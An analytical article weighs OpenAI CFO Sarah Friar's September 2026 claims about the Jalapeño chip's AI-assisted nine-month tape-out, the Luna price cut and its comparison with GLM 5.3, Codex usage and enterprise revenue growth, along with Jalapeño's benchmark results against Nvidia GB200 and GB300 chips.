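# OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar's September 2026 claims about the Jalapeño chip, the Luna price cut and enterprise growth

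## What Friar said, and the terms needed to follow it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, develops AI language models and sells access to them. Individuals mostly pay by subscription, while businesses pay by subscription or by usage. In September 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at the Communacopia + Technology Conference, a Goldman Sachs event in San Francisco for investors in technology and media companies. Friar said that OpenAI's own AI had helped it develop its Jalapeño chip in less than a year. She also said that an 80% price cut had multiplied the use of Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, and that Luna could cost customers less than Chinese models that anyone may download. According to Friar, revenue from business customers was growing faster than total revenue.

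Jalapeño cannot explain the Luna price cut, because OpenAI cut the price before it had begun deploying the chip. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), a blog post from the time of the talk, Friar wrote that OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. An investor could easily hear her claims as one story, in which AI speeds up the chip, the chip makes the model cheap, and the cheap model brings in business customers. At least one of those links did not yet exist, so each claim needs its own evidence.

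### Tokens, tiers and open weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. Companies that sell models to software developers usually bill by the token and charge a higher rate for the text the model writes than for the text it reads. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Training, the earlier work of producing the model, is a one-off expense for each model, while the total cost of inference grows with every request. Luna's price is what customers pay OpenAI for inference. News reports of the talk do not give OpenAI's own cost of providing it.

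Luna is the cheapest of the three models in the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Terra is the mid-range model and Sol is the flagship. By the time of the conference, OpenAI also had a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The claims about Luna therefore concern the bottom of OpenAI's range, where customers send large volumes of fairly routine work and the price per token matters most.

The Chinese competitors are open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-5.6 private, while the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download the weights of its GLM models. A business can run an open-weight model on its own processors or pay a cloud provider that hosts it. Several providers may host the same model at different prices, so there is no single price to compare with Luna's.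 If a business uses its own processors, its cost per token depends on how busy it keeps them.

### The remarks, claim by claim

The fullest account of the talk is a Reuters story of a few hundred words, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source* (Hu, 2026). Only one complete sentence in it is a direct quotation from Friar. The rest is paraphrase, so fine points of wording may be Hu's.

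Friar said that OpenAI had a positive experience using its own models to develop Jalapeño, and that the chip was "taped out" within nine months. Jalapeño is a custom chip, meaning it was designed for one kind of work, in this case inference for language models. OpenAI showed it to the public in late June, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). Tape-out is the point at which a design is final and goes to the factory. Engineers can't find out how well the design performs until working chips come back months later. The nine months therefore cover the design phase but not manufacturing or testing.

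Hu does not say when the nine months began or which parts of the work the models did. Nine months from the first sketch of the architecture would be much more impressive than nine months from the day when the main decisions were already in place. As Hu relays it, the claim mentions the use of AI alongside the short schedule and leaves the listener to infer that the first caused the second. OpenAI had been more direct two weeks earlier. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, published on August 25, has a section heading that states plainly that the company used AI to design the chip.

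Friar said that OpenAI had recently cut Luna's price by 80% and that the cut had helped drive a roughly tenfold increase in usage. "Helped" allows for other causes, and Luna was only a couple of months old, so it would probably have gained users even without the cut. "Usage" could mean tokens, requests or customers, which can grow at very different rates. For example, one large customer that moves an automated process to Luna might add billions of tokens but only one account. The report gives no start or end date for the comparison.

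The comparison with Chinese models is the only claim available in Friar's own words. She said that anyone who compares Luna with Z.ai's GLM 5.3 "on a cloud layer" will find that "we are cheaper". Hu's paraphrase, that Luna *could* be cheaper than running Chinese open-source alternatives through cloud providers, is broader and more tentative. (Strictly, "open-source" means more than "open-weight", since it suggests that the training code and data are also public.) Friar offered GLM 5.3 as an example, and a price advantage over one model does not carry over to every Chinese competitor. More importantly, she compared Luna with GLM 5.3 as a cloud provider sells it. She made no claim about companies that download the model and run it on their own machines, an option that is a large part of the appeal of open weights.

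OpenAI is also testing outcome-based pricing, in which a customer pays for a completed result, such as a resolved support case, instead of for tokens or seats (a fee per employee with access). Hu links the trials to pressure from companies that want a return on their AI spending, but names no customer or price. Friar was just as general about specialized industries, saying that OpenAI is concentrating on sectors including chip design, life sciences and financial services, where businesses want systems fitted to particular tasks. Only customers' results can show whether this strategy works.

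Friar said that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has 25 million users. The report does not say whether they use it weekly, use it monthly or have only tried it. Earlier counts suggest the figure is weekly and perhaps covers more than Codex. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, recounts that during July OpenAI announced successive milestones from 6 million to 10 million users for Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, combined. Around August 21 the head of Codex confirmed that the tool had passed 20 million active users that week. At that pace, 25 million by early September is believable. But the same article cites an outside tracker, TickerTrends, which put Codex's growth at only 20.8% over the four weeks to August 10. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling between July and late August, unless the official number includes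 people who reach Codex through ChatGPT or the tracker measures something else. 虎嗅网 also points out that no public data show how many of these users become high-paying business customers, which limits what investors can learn from the count.

Enterprise revenue, which comes from businesses, rose 32% from June to July, while OpenAI's overall annualized revenue rose 20%. Friar added that OpenAI had reached a roughly even split between its enterprise and consumer businesses by the middle of the year, ahead of its year-end target.

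Annualized revenue, or "run rate", is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Companies usually multiply one month's revenue by twelve, so OpenAI's annualized $40 billion in August corresponds to about $3.3 billion in a month. The result is neither what the company earned over a year nor a forecast of what it will earn. Only one of Friar's two percentages is labeled "annualized", but they are comparable as long as both come from monthly revenue, because the multiplication by twelve cancels out when one month is divided by another. The dollar level is less dependable. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* cited an unnamed source for a figure below the one OpenAI had previously signaled.

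The percentages predate September. Friar gave shareholders the 20% figure in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The article applies the 32% figure to "business customers", which could mean the number of customers or how much they spend.

### The date and the record

Friar spoke on Tuesday, September 8. Hu's story, datelined the same day, mistakenly says she spoke "on Monday", which was Labor Day, a public holiday in the United States. Goldman Sachs scheduled the conference for September 8 to 11. Friar's blog post is dated September 8, and *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026), an article in Fortune, gives the same date for the session.

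Her exact words are harder to recover, because neither OpenAI, which is private, nor Goldman Sachs appears to have published a recording or a transcript. Publicly traded companies often broadcast such sessions. Disney (2026), for example, promised a live stream of its finance chief's appearance at the same conference and a recording on its website afterwards. The blog post does not cover Luna or enterprise revenue growth, so it cannot replace a transcript.

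Journalists attended the session, and Hu was not the only one to report on it. CNBC ran its own account, and 杨 relayed it to Chinese readers in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. In that version, Friar called the enterprise business very strong, said the consumer side was also growing at a decent rate, and gave the same figures of 32% and 20%. Estrada repeats both figures too, so there is little doubt that Friar gave them. But the record of what she said that day about the nine-month tape-out, the tenfold rise and the comparison with GLM 5.3 is essentially one short news story.

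### Why a finance chief was courting investors

Friar joined OpenAI as chief financial officer in June 2024, according to TelecomTalk. OpenAI's biography says she was finance chief of the payments company Square when it listed in 2015 and helped take the neighborhood network Nextdoor public in 2021. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on the race to build artificial general intelligence* introduces her as the bank's former head of technology equity research, the department that advises investors like those in this audience on technology shares. At the 2025 conference, she said OpenAI's revenue would roughly triple that year to about $13 billion and declined to give a timetable for a listing, as Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI CFO* (2025) reported.

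On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the registration statement that US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. On August 19, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, and possibly sooner if business kept accelerating, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Because the filing is confidential, the public can't check Friar's numbers against the accounts in it.

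OpenAI was also behind its main American rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had annualized revenue of about $65 billion at the end of July, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI, by the figures in 虎嗅网. The second quarter was the first in which Anthropic's revenue was higher, at $11.6 billion against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that OpenAI's losses were widening at the same time. OpenAI also faced competition from Chinese open-weight models, which buyers tend to think of as the cheap option. Hu presents the low prices and the industry-specific products as OpenAI's response to both Anthropic and the Chinese models. Friar therefore had good reason to pick a month in which enterprise revenue grew faster than the total, and a comparison in which Luna beats a Chinese model on price, though that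 does not make either claim false.

OpenAI has since postponed the listing. Estrada reported that three days after the talk, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune it would not happen in 2026 and gave safety as a reason. By December 1 the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). OpenAI was then trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026), a brief item from December 4, reports that OpenAI has no plan to list for the time being, which may mean only that it has not set a date.

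Outsiders can check some of Friar's claims against public documents. For others they depend on numbers that only OpenAI holds.

| Claim | Kind of evidence available |
|---|---|
| Jalapeño taped out within nine months | OpenAI's own chronology of the project |
| OpenAI's models helped develop the chip | Engineers' accounts of the tasks the models did; benchmark tests show how good the chip is, not who designed it |
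| An 80% price cut helped raise Luna's usage about tenfold | Published prices for the cut; usage counts from before and after for the rise |
| Luna is cheaper than GLM 5.3 "on a cloud layer" | Price lists from OpenAI and from cloud providers |
| OpenAI is trying outcome-based pricing | Contracts and published terms that charge for results |
| OpenAI is focusing on chip design, life sciences and financial services | Deployments at named customers |
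| Codex has 25 million users | OpenAI's own counts; an outside tracker's growth estimates |
| Enterprise revenue rose 32% from June to July, against 20% overall | Figures that OpenAI gave to investors, shareholders and staff; no public accounts |

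## Engineers' accounts of how AI helped design the chip

OpenAI has described particular circuits in Jalapeño that its models made smaller or faster, which is good evidence that AI contributed to the design. The evidence that AI accounts for the nine-month schedule is much weaker. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the most specific estimate of the time AI saved, a matter of weeks, and the project had other advantages that could explain its speed.

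### What the models did at each stage

Chip design begins with the architecture, which sets how many computing units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how data moves between the two. OpenAI started Jalapeño's design from scratch. In its June 24 announcement, *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip*, OpenAI (2026) said it drew on its plans for future models and its experience running current ones. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware program, credited close collaboration with OpenAI's researchers.

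AI seems to have helped at this stage mainly by trying out alternatives. In the August post on the chip's first results, OpenAI said AI had sped up development by "exploring implementations" and by iterating on the computations the chip would have to run. OpenAI did not attribute any particular architectural decision to a model in either post.

In the next stage, logic design, engineers describe the circuits in detail in a language such as SystemVerilog. Software then converts the description into standard cells, the small ready-made components that make up a chip's logic. OpenAI has given the most detail about this stage, though only since it published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* on November 18, ten weeks after Friar spoke. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026), describes the findings.

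OpenAI began using its models on Jalapeño's design in early 2025 and applied them to the two parts of the chip that do the calculations. The matrix unit multiplies large grids of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. AI redesigned a multiplier in this unit so that it took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle, the chip's basic unit of time, instead of two. It also shrank an adder by about 15% without slowing it down. The vector unit performs other operations on many numbers in parallel. Its savings came from adders, multipliers and circuits that convert between number formats, sum results or compute special functions. The models tried different ways of arranging the logic and splitting a calculation into steps. In some places this let circuits share components, and in others it reduced the storage needed for intermediate results.

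The design team estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of standard cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. The saving for the whole chip is presumably smaller, because these percentages leave out its memory and networking circuits. Space is still valuable, because OpenAI could not have made the chip bigger to fit in more computing units. Tom's Hardware described Jalapeño as "reticle-sized", meaning about as large as a factory can print in one piece.

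Brockman had described the same kind of work in a podcast, apparently the episode that OpenAI released with its October 2025 announcement of a partnership with the chip company Broadcom. According to *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, a digest of press coverage, he said that the team took components people had already optimized and had the models look for further improvements, which led to "massive area reductions". He thought that human designers would eventually have found all of these improvements. He said that OpenAI's experts would recognize one as already on their list, but among about 20 items that would have taken them another month to reach.

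Verification, the search for errors, runs alongside logic design and often takes more effort. If engineers find an error only after the chip has been made, the company may have to correct the design and pay for another round of manufacturing, which adds months. OpenAI said in August that AI had shortened the "design, measurement, and verification loops", in which engineers change a circuit, measure the effect and check that the circuit still works. That could save a lot of time, since a team repeats this cycle many times. But OpenAI gave no example from Jalapeño and didn't say how much shorter the cycle became. It has given more detail about its later work on AMD's designs, in which it used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design tools, to check that each rewritten circuit behaved like the original.

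Physical layout turns the chip's logic into a plan of where every cell and wire will go. OpenAI did not claim in its June or August posts that AI did this work on Jalapeño, and it credits Broadcom with the chip's "silicon implementation", a term that normally includes layout. Some coverage went much further, including *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 whose headline claims that AI designed the chip itself. OpenAI said in June that its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process".

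After tape-out, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chip with its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. When the first samples came back, engineers had to bring them up, which means powering them on, testing each function and tracking down faults. OpenAI says earlier generations of its models helped with this too, but doesn't say how. By June 24 the samples were running AI workloads, including one of OpenAI's coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in the lab at the speed and power intended for production. The team also confirmed during bring-up that the circuits the models had improved worked in the physical chip, which matters because a circuit that looks better in design software can still fail in silicon.

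On August 25, engineers were still qualifying the chip, which means establishing that it works reliably enough for mass production. OpenAI was also still improving the software and preparing to operate Jalapeño at scale.

### Nine months and 16 months

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring for the team to tape-out. OpenAI counts nine months from "initial design" to tape-out. Both figures can be right, because they probably measure from different starting points to the same event.

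| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Design work begins, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI starts using its models on the design |
| Around October or November 2025 | Tape-out, if the 16 months began in mid-2024 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI presents the chip while samples run in its lab |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes the first performance results; qualification continues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |

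Nine months before October or November 2025 is January or February 2025, which fits the date when OpenAI began to use its models. The longer count therefore includes roughly seven months when OpenAI was building the team and, according to Shan and colleagues, already designing. OpenAI doesn't explain in its June or August post how that early work differs from the "initial design" that starts its own count, so the main architectural decisions may have been made before that count began.

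Ben Lorica ran into the same ambiguity when he interviewed Ho a week after the August announcement. He opened by saying that he had heard 16 months, 19 months and nine. Nineteen months before the same tape-out would be spring 2024. In his written introduction to the interview, *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica (2026) says that AI helped compress "parts of the development cycle" to nine months. This claim is narrower than Friar's and fits the dates better.

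OpenAI's June announcement also describes the timeline more loosely in a summary line at the top, "from design to production in nine months", though the text below gives tape-out as the end point. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a commentary from the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists the work that remained between tape-out and large-scale production: testing the silicon, raising the share of usable chips per wafer, building complete systems and maturing the software. The project will have taken about two and a half years from the start of design work to the planned first deployment.

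How unusual the schedule is depends on whether it is counted as nine months or sixteen. 凤凰网 puts the normal design time for a high-performance custom chip at 18 to 24 months, without citing a source, and adds that Google releases a new generation of its TPU, the best-known chip of this kind, about every two years. Nine months is 50% to about 63% shorter than that normal time, while sixteen months is only 11% to 33% shorter. The sixteen-month comparison is probably fairer if the normal time includes early architectural work, but 凤凰网 does not specify whether it does. OpenAI says it believes its program was the fastest ever for an advanced high-performance chip.

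Google's first TPU shows that a rich company with a capable team and a narrow purpose could develop a chip very quickly before language models could help. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google wrote in 2017 that the company had designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. It was far simpler than Jalapeño and was made with an older manufacturing process, so the two projects are not really comparable. But Google's 15 months included manufacturing and installation in data centers, which OpenAI's nine months do not.

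### Why the project was fast

In June, OpenAI attributed the speed of the chip's development to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models, which had accelerated parts of the work. By August it was crediting AI with "enabling the team" to reach tape-out in nine months, and it did not mention Broadcom in that passage. The later claim gives AI more credit, but OpenAI did not publish with it a comparison of how long any task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it.

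Broadcom did a large share of the work. OpenAI did the core design, while Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. Broadcom also handled the silicon implementation and supplied the networking technology. A third company, the electronics manufacturer Celestica, contributed the circuit boards and racks and integrated them into complete systems. When OpenAI (2025) announced the partnership in October 2025, it mentioned "long-standing agreements" with Broadcom to develop and supply the chips, so Broadcom had been involved well before the announcement. OpenAI was new to making chips, but Broadcom had spent years helping Google turn TPU designs into working chips.

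OpenAI's own team was experienced too. Its leader, Richard Ho, helped build several generations of the TPU at Google, worked on the Anton supercomputers at D. E. Shaw Research and co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's speaker biography, *Richard Ho*. His verification experience was relevant because that is one of the stages where a new team can easily lose months.

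Shan and colleagues also point to money and sensible design choices. Money can speed up chip design because a company can hire more engineers and run more simulations at once. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that OpenAI built Jalapeño for inference rather than training. A chip with one main job has fewer requirements to meet and fewer features to verify.

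Shan and colleagues nevertheless agree with OpenAI. They call the timeline "insane" and conclude that claims about AI accelerating chip design are real. Their view carries some weight because they know the industry well and visited OpenAI's labs. But they then write that the result "comes as no surprise", given that OpenAI spent heavily, made pragmatic decisions and had an excellent team. If those factors alone would have made a fast project unsurprising, the speed is little evidence that AI helped. Although a lab visit can establish that the chip works, it can't show how long the engineers would have needed without the models.

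Other reports do not close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026), based on an interview with Ho, describes typical development timelines as cut in half. Nine months is half of 18, so this may be a comparison with an ordinary project, which would not isolate the effect of AI. According to Hertz's *Meet Jalapeño* (2026), Brockman told CNBC that it was surprising how much AI had shortened the schedule. But his more detailed remarks on the podcast were about weeks of work and another month for the experts to get through their list.

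Even that month may not have come off the schedule. OpenAI said in August that AI's work on the arithmetic circuits had let it fit more computing performance into the chip "on schedule". So without the models, the team might have taped out on the same date with a somewhat less powerful chip. Faster verification, though, could have brought the date forward. OpenAI could support that claim by publishing how many rounds of checking the team went through and how long each took, compared with similar work its engineers had done before.

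A proper test of AI's contribution would need two teams of equal skill and budget to design the same chip, one with AI and one without, and nobody is likely to pay for that. OpenAI's second-generation chip, which the company described in August as deep in development, will not settle the question either. If it arrives faster, better models could be the reason, but the team will also have the experience and much of the design work from the first chip.

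### AI-written code for the chip

OpenAI has firmer numbers for what happened after the chip existed. A new chip needs kernels, which are small, heavily optimized programs that each carry out one of a model's basic operations. Writing them is slow, specialized work because the programmer has to split each operation across many processing units and keep them all supplied with data. Poor kernels can make a chip run much slower than its hardware allows.

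OpenAI compared AI-written code with existing code by human experts for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS, its open-weight model. Attention blocks work out how the tokens in a text relate to one another, and mixture-of-experts blocks send each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks. On the selected blocks, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the experts' code.

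This comparison is much better evidence than the nine months, because both versions perform the same operation on the same chip and anyone with access to the hardware can time them. OpenAI says the figures do not apply to the whole model. If the selected blocks took up half of the model's running time, making them 1.8 times faster would make the whole model only about 1.3 times faster. OpenAI also chose which blocks to report, and it doesn't say how often the AI-written code was slower or how much effort the experts put into theirs. Human-written kernels for a chip this new may have had plenty of room for improvement.

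OpenAI's other example is adapting the chip to new models. Using Codex with a model it calls GPT-Astra, the team brought three open-weight models to high performance within two months, although none had been in the original production plan. They are probably GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, the three for which OpenAI published results. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics and chip industry, reports that the work required no kernel engineers. That would be a considerable saving for a company that wants to run many models, but in its own post OpenAI says only that the team used Codex.

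Shan and colleagues checked whether the code produced correct results for the models they saw running on Jalapeño. The models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, matched those from Nvidia chips. OpenAI also showed them the chip running the video game *Doom*, which it had ported using only prompts to Codex. The game was a joke, but it suggests that Codex can program Jalapeño for work quite unlike running a language model.

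OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño with this in mind. Engineers can specify where data sits, when it moves and how different parts of the chip synchronize, and the hardware behaves predictably enough for AI to find an efficient arrangement. AI's ability to write kernels may therefore depend partly on the chip, and the results might not carry over to hardware that is harder to program. TechInsights says software is still a weak point of Jalapeño, as is common for a first-generation chip.

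### AlphaChip and later research

Engineers used AI in chip design before today's language models existed, and it was already hard to prove how much it helped. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* for placing large blocks such as memories, which is one part of physical layout. Ho was a co-author. The method used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The researchers reported that it produced layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Google later named it AlphaChip and used it for three generations of TPUs, as 凤凰网 notes.

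The article leaves out the dispute that followed. Critics objected that Google had not released enough data and code for others to reproduce the results. In 2023, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported that their reimplementation generally did worse than commercial software and an older optimization technique, simulated annealing. Google's researchers answered that the critics had skipped the method's pre-training on earlier chips and had given it far too little computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper, did not retract it, and published an addendum in 2024. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that it is useful in practice, but the two sides never agreed on how it compares with the best alternatives.

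OpenAI's November post includes an experiment that outsiders could more easily repeat because it uses two public processor designs, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both are small cores built on RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor understands. OpenAI gave each of its models the source description of a core and asked for a version that could execute more instructions per second. A design scored zero if it failed correctness tests or grew to more than 16 times the original area. For the rest, OpenAI multiplied the number of instructions the core completed per clock cycle, measured on programs the model had not seen, by the highest clock speed that design software predicted. It set the fastest result at 1.0 and averaged the scores, including zeros.

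日本時事新聞 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores, using about 112,000 tokens per attempt. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. Among the cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores. The models that OpenAI used on Jalapeño in early 2025 were several generations older than any of these, so their contribution to that chip is a poor guide to what current models could do for the next one.

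OpenAI then withheld the existing design and gave the models only written requirements and a template for connecting the core to other components. The models had to work out how data would flow through the core and how many steps each instruction would take. All five models OpenAI compared scored higher on this task than when they improved an existing design. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. The two experiments included 9,881 graded attempts in total.

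The higher scores do not necessarily mean that the models are better at designing from scratch. OpenAI acknowledges that a model starting from written requirements can leave out features of the original core, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that contribute little to speed in the test. These cores are also tiny compared with Jalapeño, and OpenAI estimated their clock speeds before physical layout, when the actual wire lengths are still unknown. OpenAI suggests requiring the missing features, tightening the area limit and checking the timing after layout, which would make the test more like commercial chip design.

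## Benchmark tests of the finished chip

Jalapeño works, and it uses power more efficiently than the Nvidia chips OpenAI compared it with. In tests OpenAI published in August 2026, it processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt and returned complete answers 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner. Per chip, it did better than the Nvidia chips on one of the three models and worse on the other two. OpenAI did not test Jalapeño on long agent sessions, one of the uses it was designed for, or against Nvidia's newest hardware.

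### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens in parallel and use each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. The speed of the chip's arithmetic therefore limits how fast prefill runs.

In the second phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the earlier text. The chip does little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can travel from memory to the processor, now limits its speed. Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño's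 bandwidth at 15.4 terabytes per second. If a model needed 20 gigabytes of parameters for each token, a single chip could write at most 770 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic.

Operators can generate more tokens from each memory read by batching requests. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to compute the next token for, say, 100 users. Total throughput rises, but each user waits longer for each token because every step involves more work. The same hardware can therefore serve many users slowly or a few quickly, so comparing chips at a single setting can be misleading.

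### How the design keeps data local

Moving data takes time and power, and Jalapeño is designed largely to move less of it. Its matrix unit, according to TechInsights, is a weight-stationary systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which the model's parameters stay in place while the data flow past them. Google's TPU works in a similar way, but Jalapeño can also handle smaller blocks of numbers, so it should waste less capacity when a model's dimensions do not fit the hardware neatly.

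OpenAI divided Jalapeño's cores and memory into slices. Each group of cores has fast access to its own slice of memory, which holds a share of the parameters and the KV cache, and a dedicated network coordinates the slices. On a graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's, data pass through a more complicated memory system, and the GPU needs large batches to hide the delays. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño's advantage to be greatest when it serves only a few users at a time, and it did best in the tests under those conditions.

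The drawback is that Jalapeño relies on prefetching, in which the hardware fetches data before the program needs them. If the data arrive late, the core waits. Most competing AI chips leave the fetching to software, which is more predictable. OpenAI instead uses Codex to search for code that makes the prefetching work well.

OpenAI also uses every chip for both prefill and decode. Operators of Nvidia systems often give each phase its own pool of chips, which lets them tune each pool for its job. That works well while the mix of long prompts and long answers stays steady, but when the mix changes, one pool can sit idle while requests queue for the other. The system must also send each request's KV cache across the network between the pools. With a single pool, some circuits in every chip are idle during each phase, but any chip can take the next request. Shan and colleagues find OpenAI's choice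 sensible for traffic that varies through the day, though they accept that separate pools can perform better where demand is large and predictable.

### The August results

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three open-weight models using InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark suite. It compared the chip with two from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 on GPT-OSS 120B and the more powerful GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. Throughput per kilowatt is the number of tokens processed per second for each kilowatt of rated chip power. OpenAI labels its totals "mixed", which apparently means they combine tokens read and tokens written. If so, about eight-ninths of the tokens counted come from prompts.

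| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak throughput per kilowatt, Jalapeño | 85,448 | 19,641 | 18,195 |
| Peak throughput per kilowatt, Nvidia | 44,960 | 11,781 | 11,862 |
| Jalapeño's advantage | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| Seconds for a complete answer, Jalapeño | 1.03 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Seconds for a complete answer, Nvidia | 1.80 | 5.99 | 5.31 |
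| Top writing speed for one user, Jalapeño (tokens per second) | 1,459 | 700 | 694 |
| Top writing speed for one user, Nvidia (tokens per second) | 535 | 169 | 182 |

Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the difference between 169 and 700 tokens per second, because both are much faster than people read. It matters more for an agent, which has to finish each step before it starts the next. For an agent that takes 50 steps, each as long as the DeepSeek test request, the total wait would fall from about five minutes to less than a minute and a half. But an operator can't get the highest throughput and the fastest answers at once, because they come from opposite ends of the range of settings.

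Jalapeño's largest advantage in throughput per kilowatt, 1.9 times, comes from the only comparison with the older GB200. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that OpenAI did not publish a GB300 figure for GPT-OSS.

### Why some ratios exceed 50

OpenAI also lists far larger throughput advantages of 53.7 times on GPT-OSS, 56.1 times on Kimi and 104.3 times on DeepSeek. It got these figures by comparing the throughput of both systems at the fastest speed at which the Nvidia system could generate text for one user.

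On DeepSeek, that speed is 169 tokens per second. The GB300 then processes only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, about 1% of its peak. Jalapeño can generate tokens four times as fast, so at 169 tokens per second it can still serve many users at once. It processes 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt at that speed, which is 62% of its peak and about 104 times the GB300's figure.

At its fastest setting, the Nvidia system is probably handling one request at a time. Shan and colleagues say it does this for GPT-OSS, and the DeepSeek figures are consistent with that. A 9,000-token request that takes 5.99 seconds runs at about 1,500 tokens per second. At 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, that requires nearly 13 kilowatts, or about nine GB300 chips serving a single user. Few operators would run a service this way unless customers paid a great deal for the extra speed.

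The ratio of 104 is therefore correct for that setting but is a poor guide to ordinary use. At slower settings, the GB300 can batch more requests, so the gap shrinks. The GB300 can't run faster than 169 tokens per second, so no ratio can be calculated above that speed.

Nvidia's new Rubin generation has produced similar headlines. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Rubin delivered about twice the GB300's throughput per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times at 200. At 300 it delivered 5.4 times as much, but only because the GB300 had reached its last workable setting and could barely run.

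### Per kilowatt and per chip

TechRadar sees "a certain degree of cherry-picking" in OpenAI's decision to compare throughput per kilowatt instead of per chip. Jalapeño has a rated power of 700 watts, against 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300, so dividing by power helps it. Multiplying each peak by the chip's rated power in kilowatts reverses the step:

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per chip | Nvidia, tokens per second per chip | Jalapeño relative to Nvidia |
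|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 × 0.7 = 59,814 | 44,960 × 1.2 = 53,952 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 × 0.7 = 13,749 | 11,781 × 1.4 = 16,493 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 × 0.7 = 12,737 | 11,862 × 1.4 = 16,607 | 0.77 |

Jalapeño is 11% ahead of the GB200 per chip, but 17% and 23% behind the GB300. That is still respectable, because a GB300 has two large processor dies (pieces of silicon) and Jalapeño has one.

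Throughput per kilowatt matters most to a company that has money for more chips but no electricity connection for them. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI is such a company, limited more by data-center power than by budget or floor space. One megawatt of rated chip power is enough for about 1,430 Jalapeños or 714 GB300s. On DeepSeek, the Jalapeños would process 19.6 million tokens per second at their peak and the GB300s 11.8 million.

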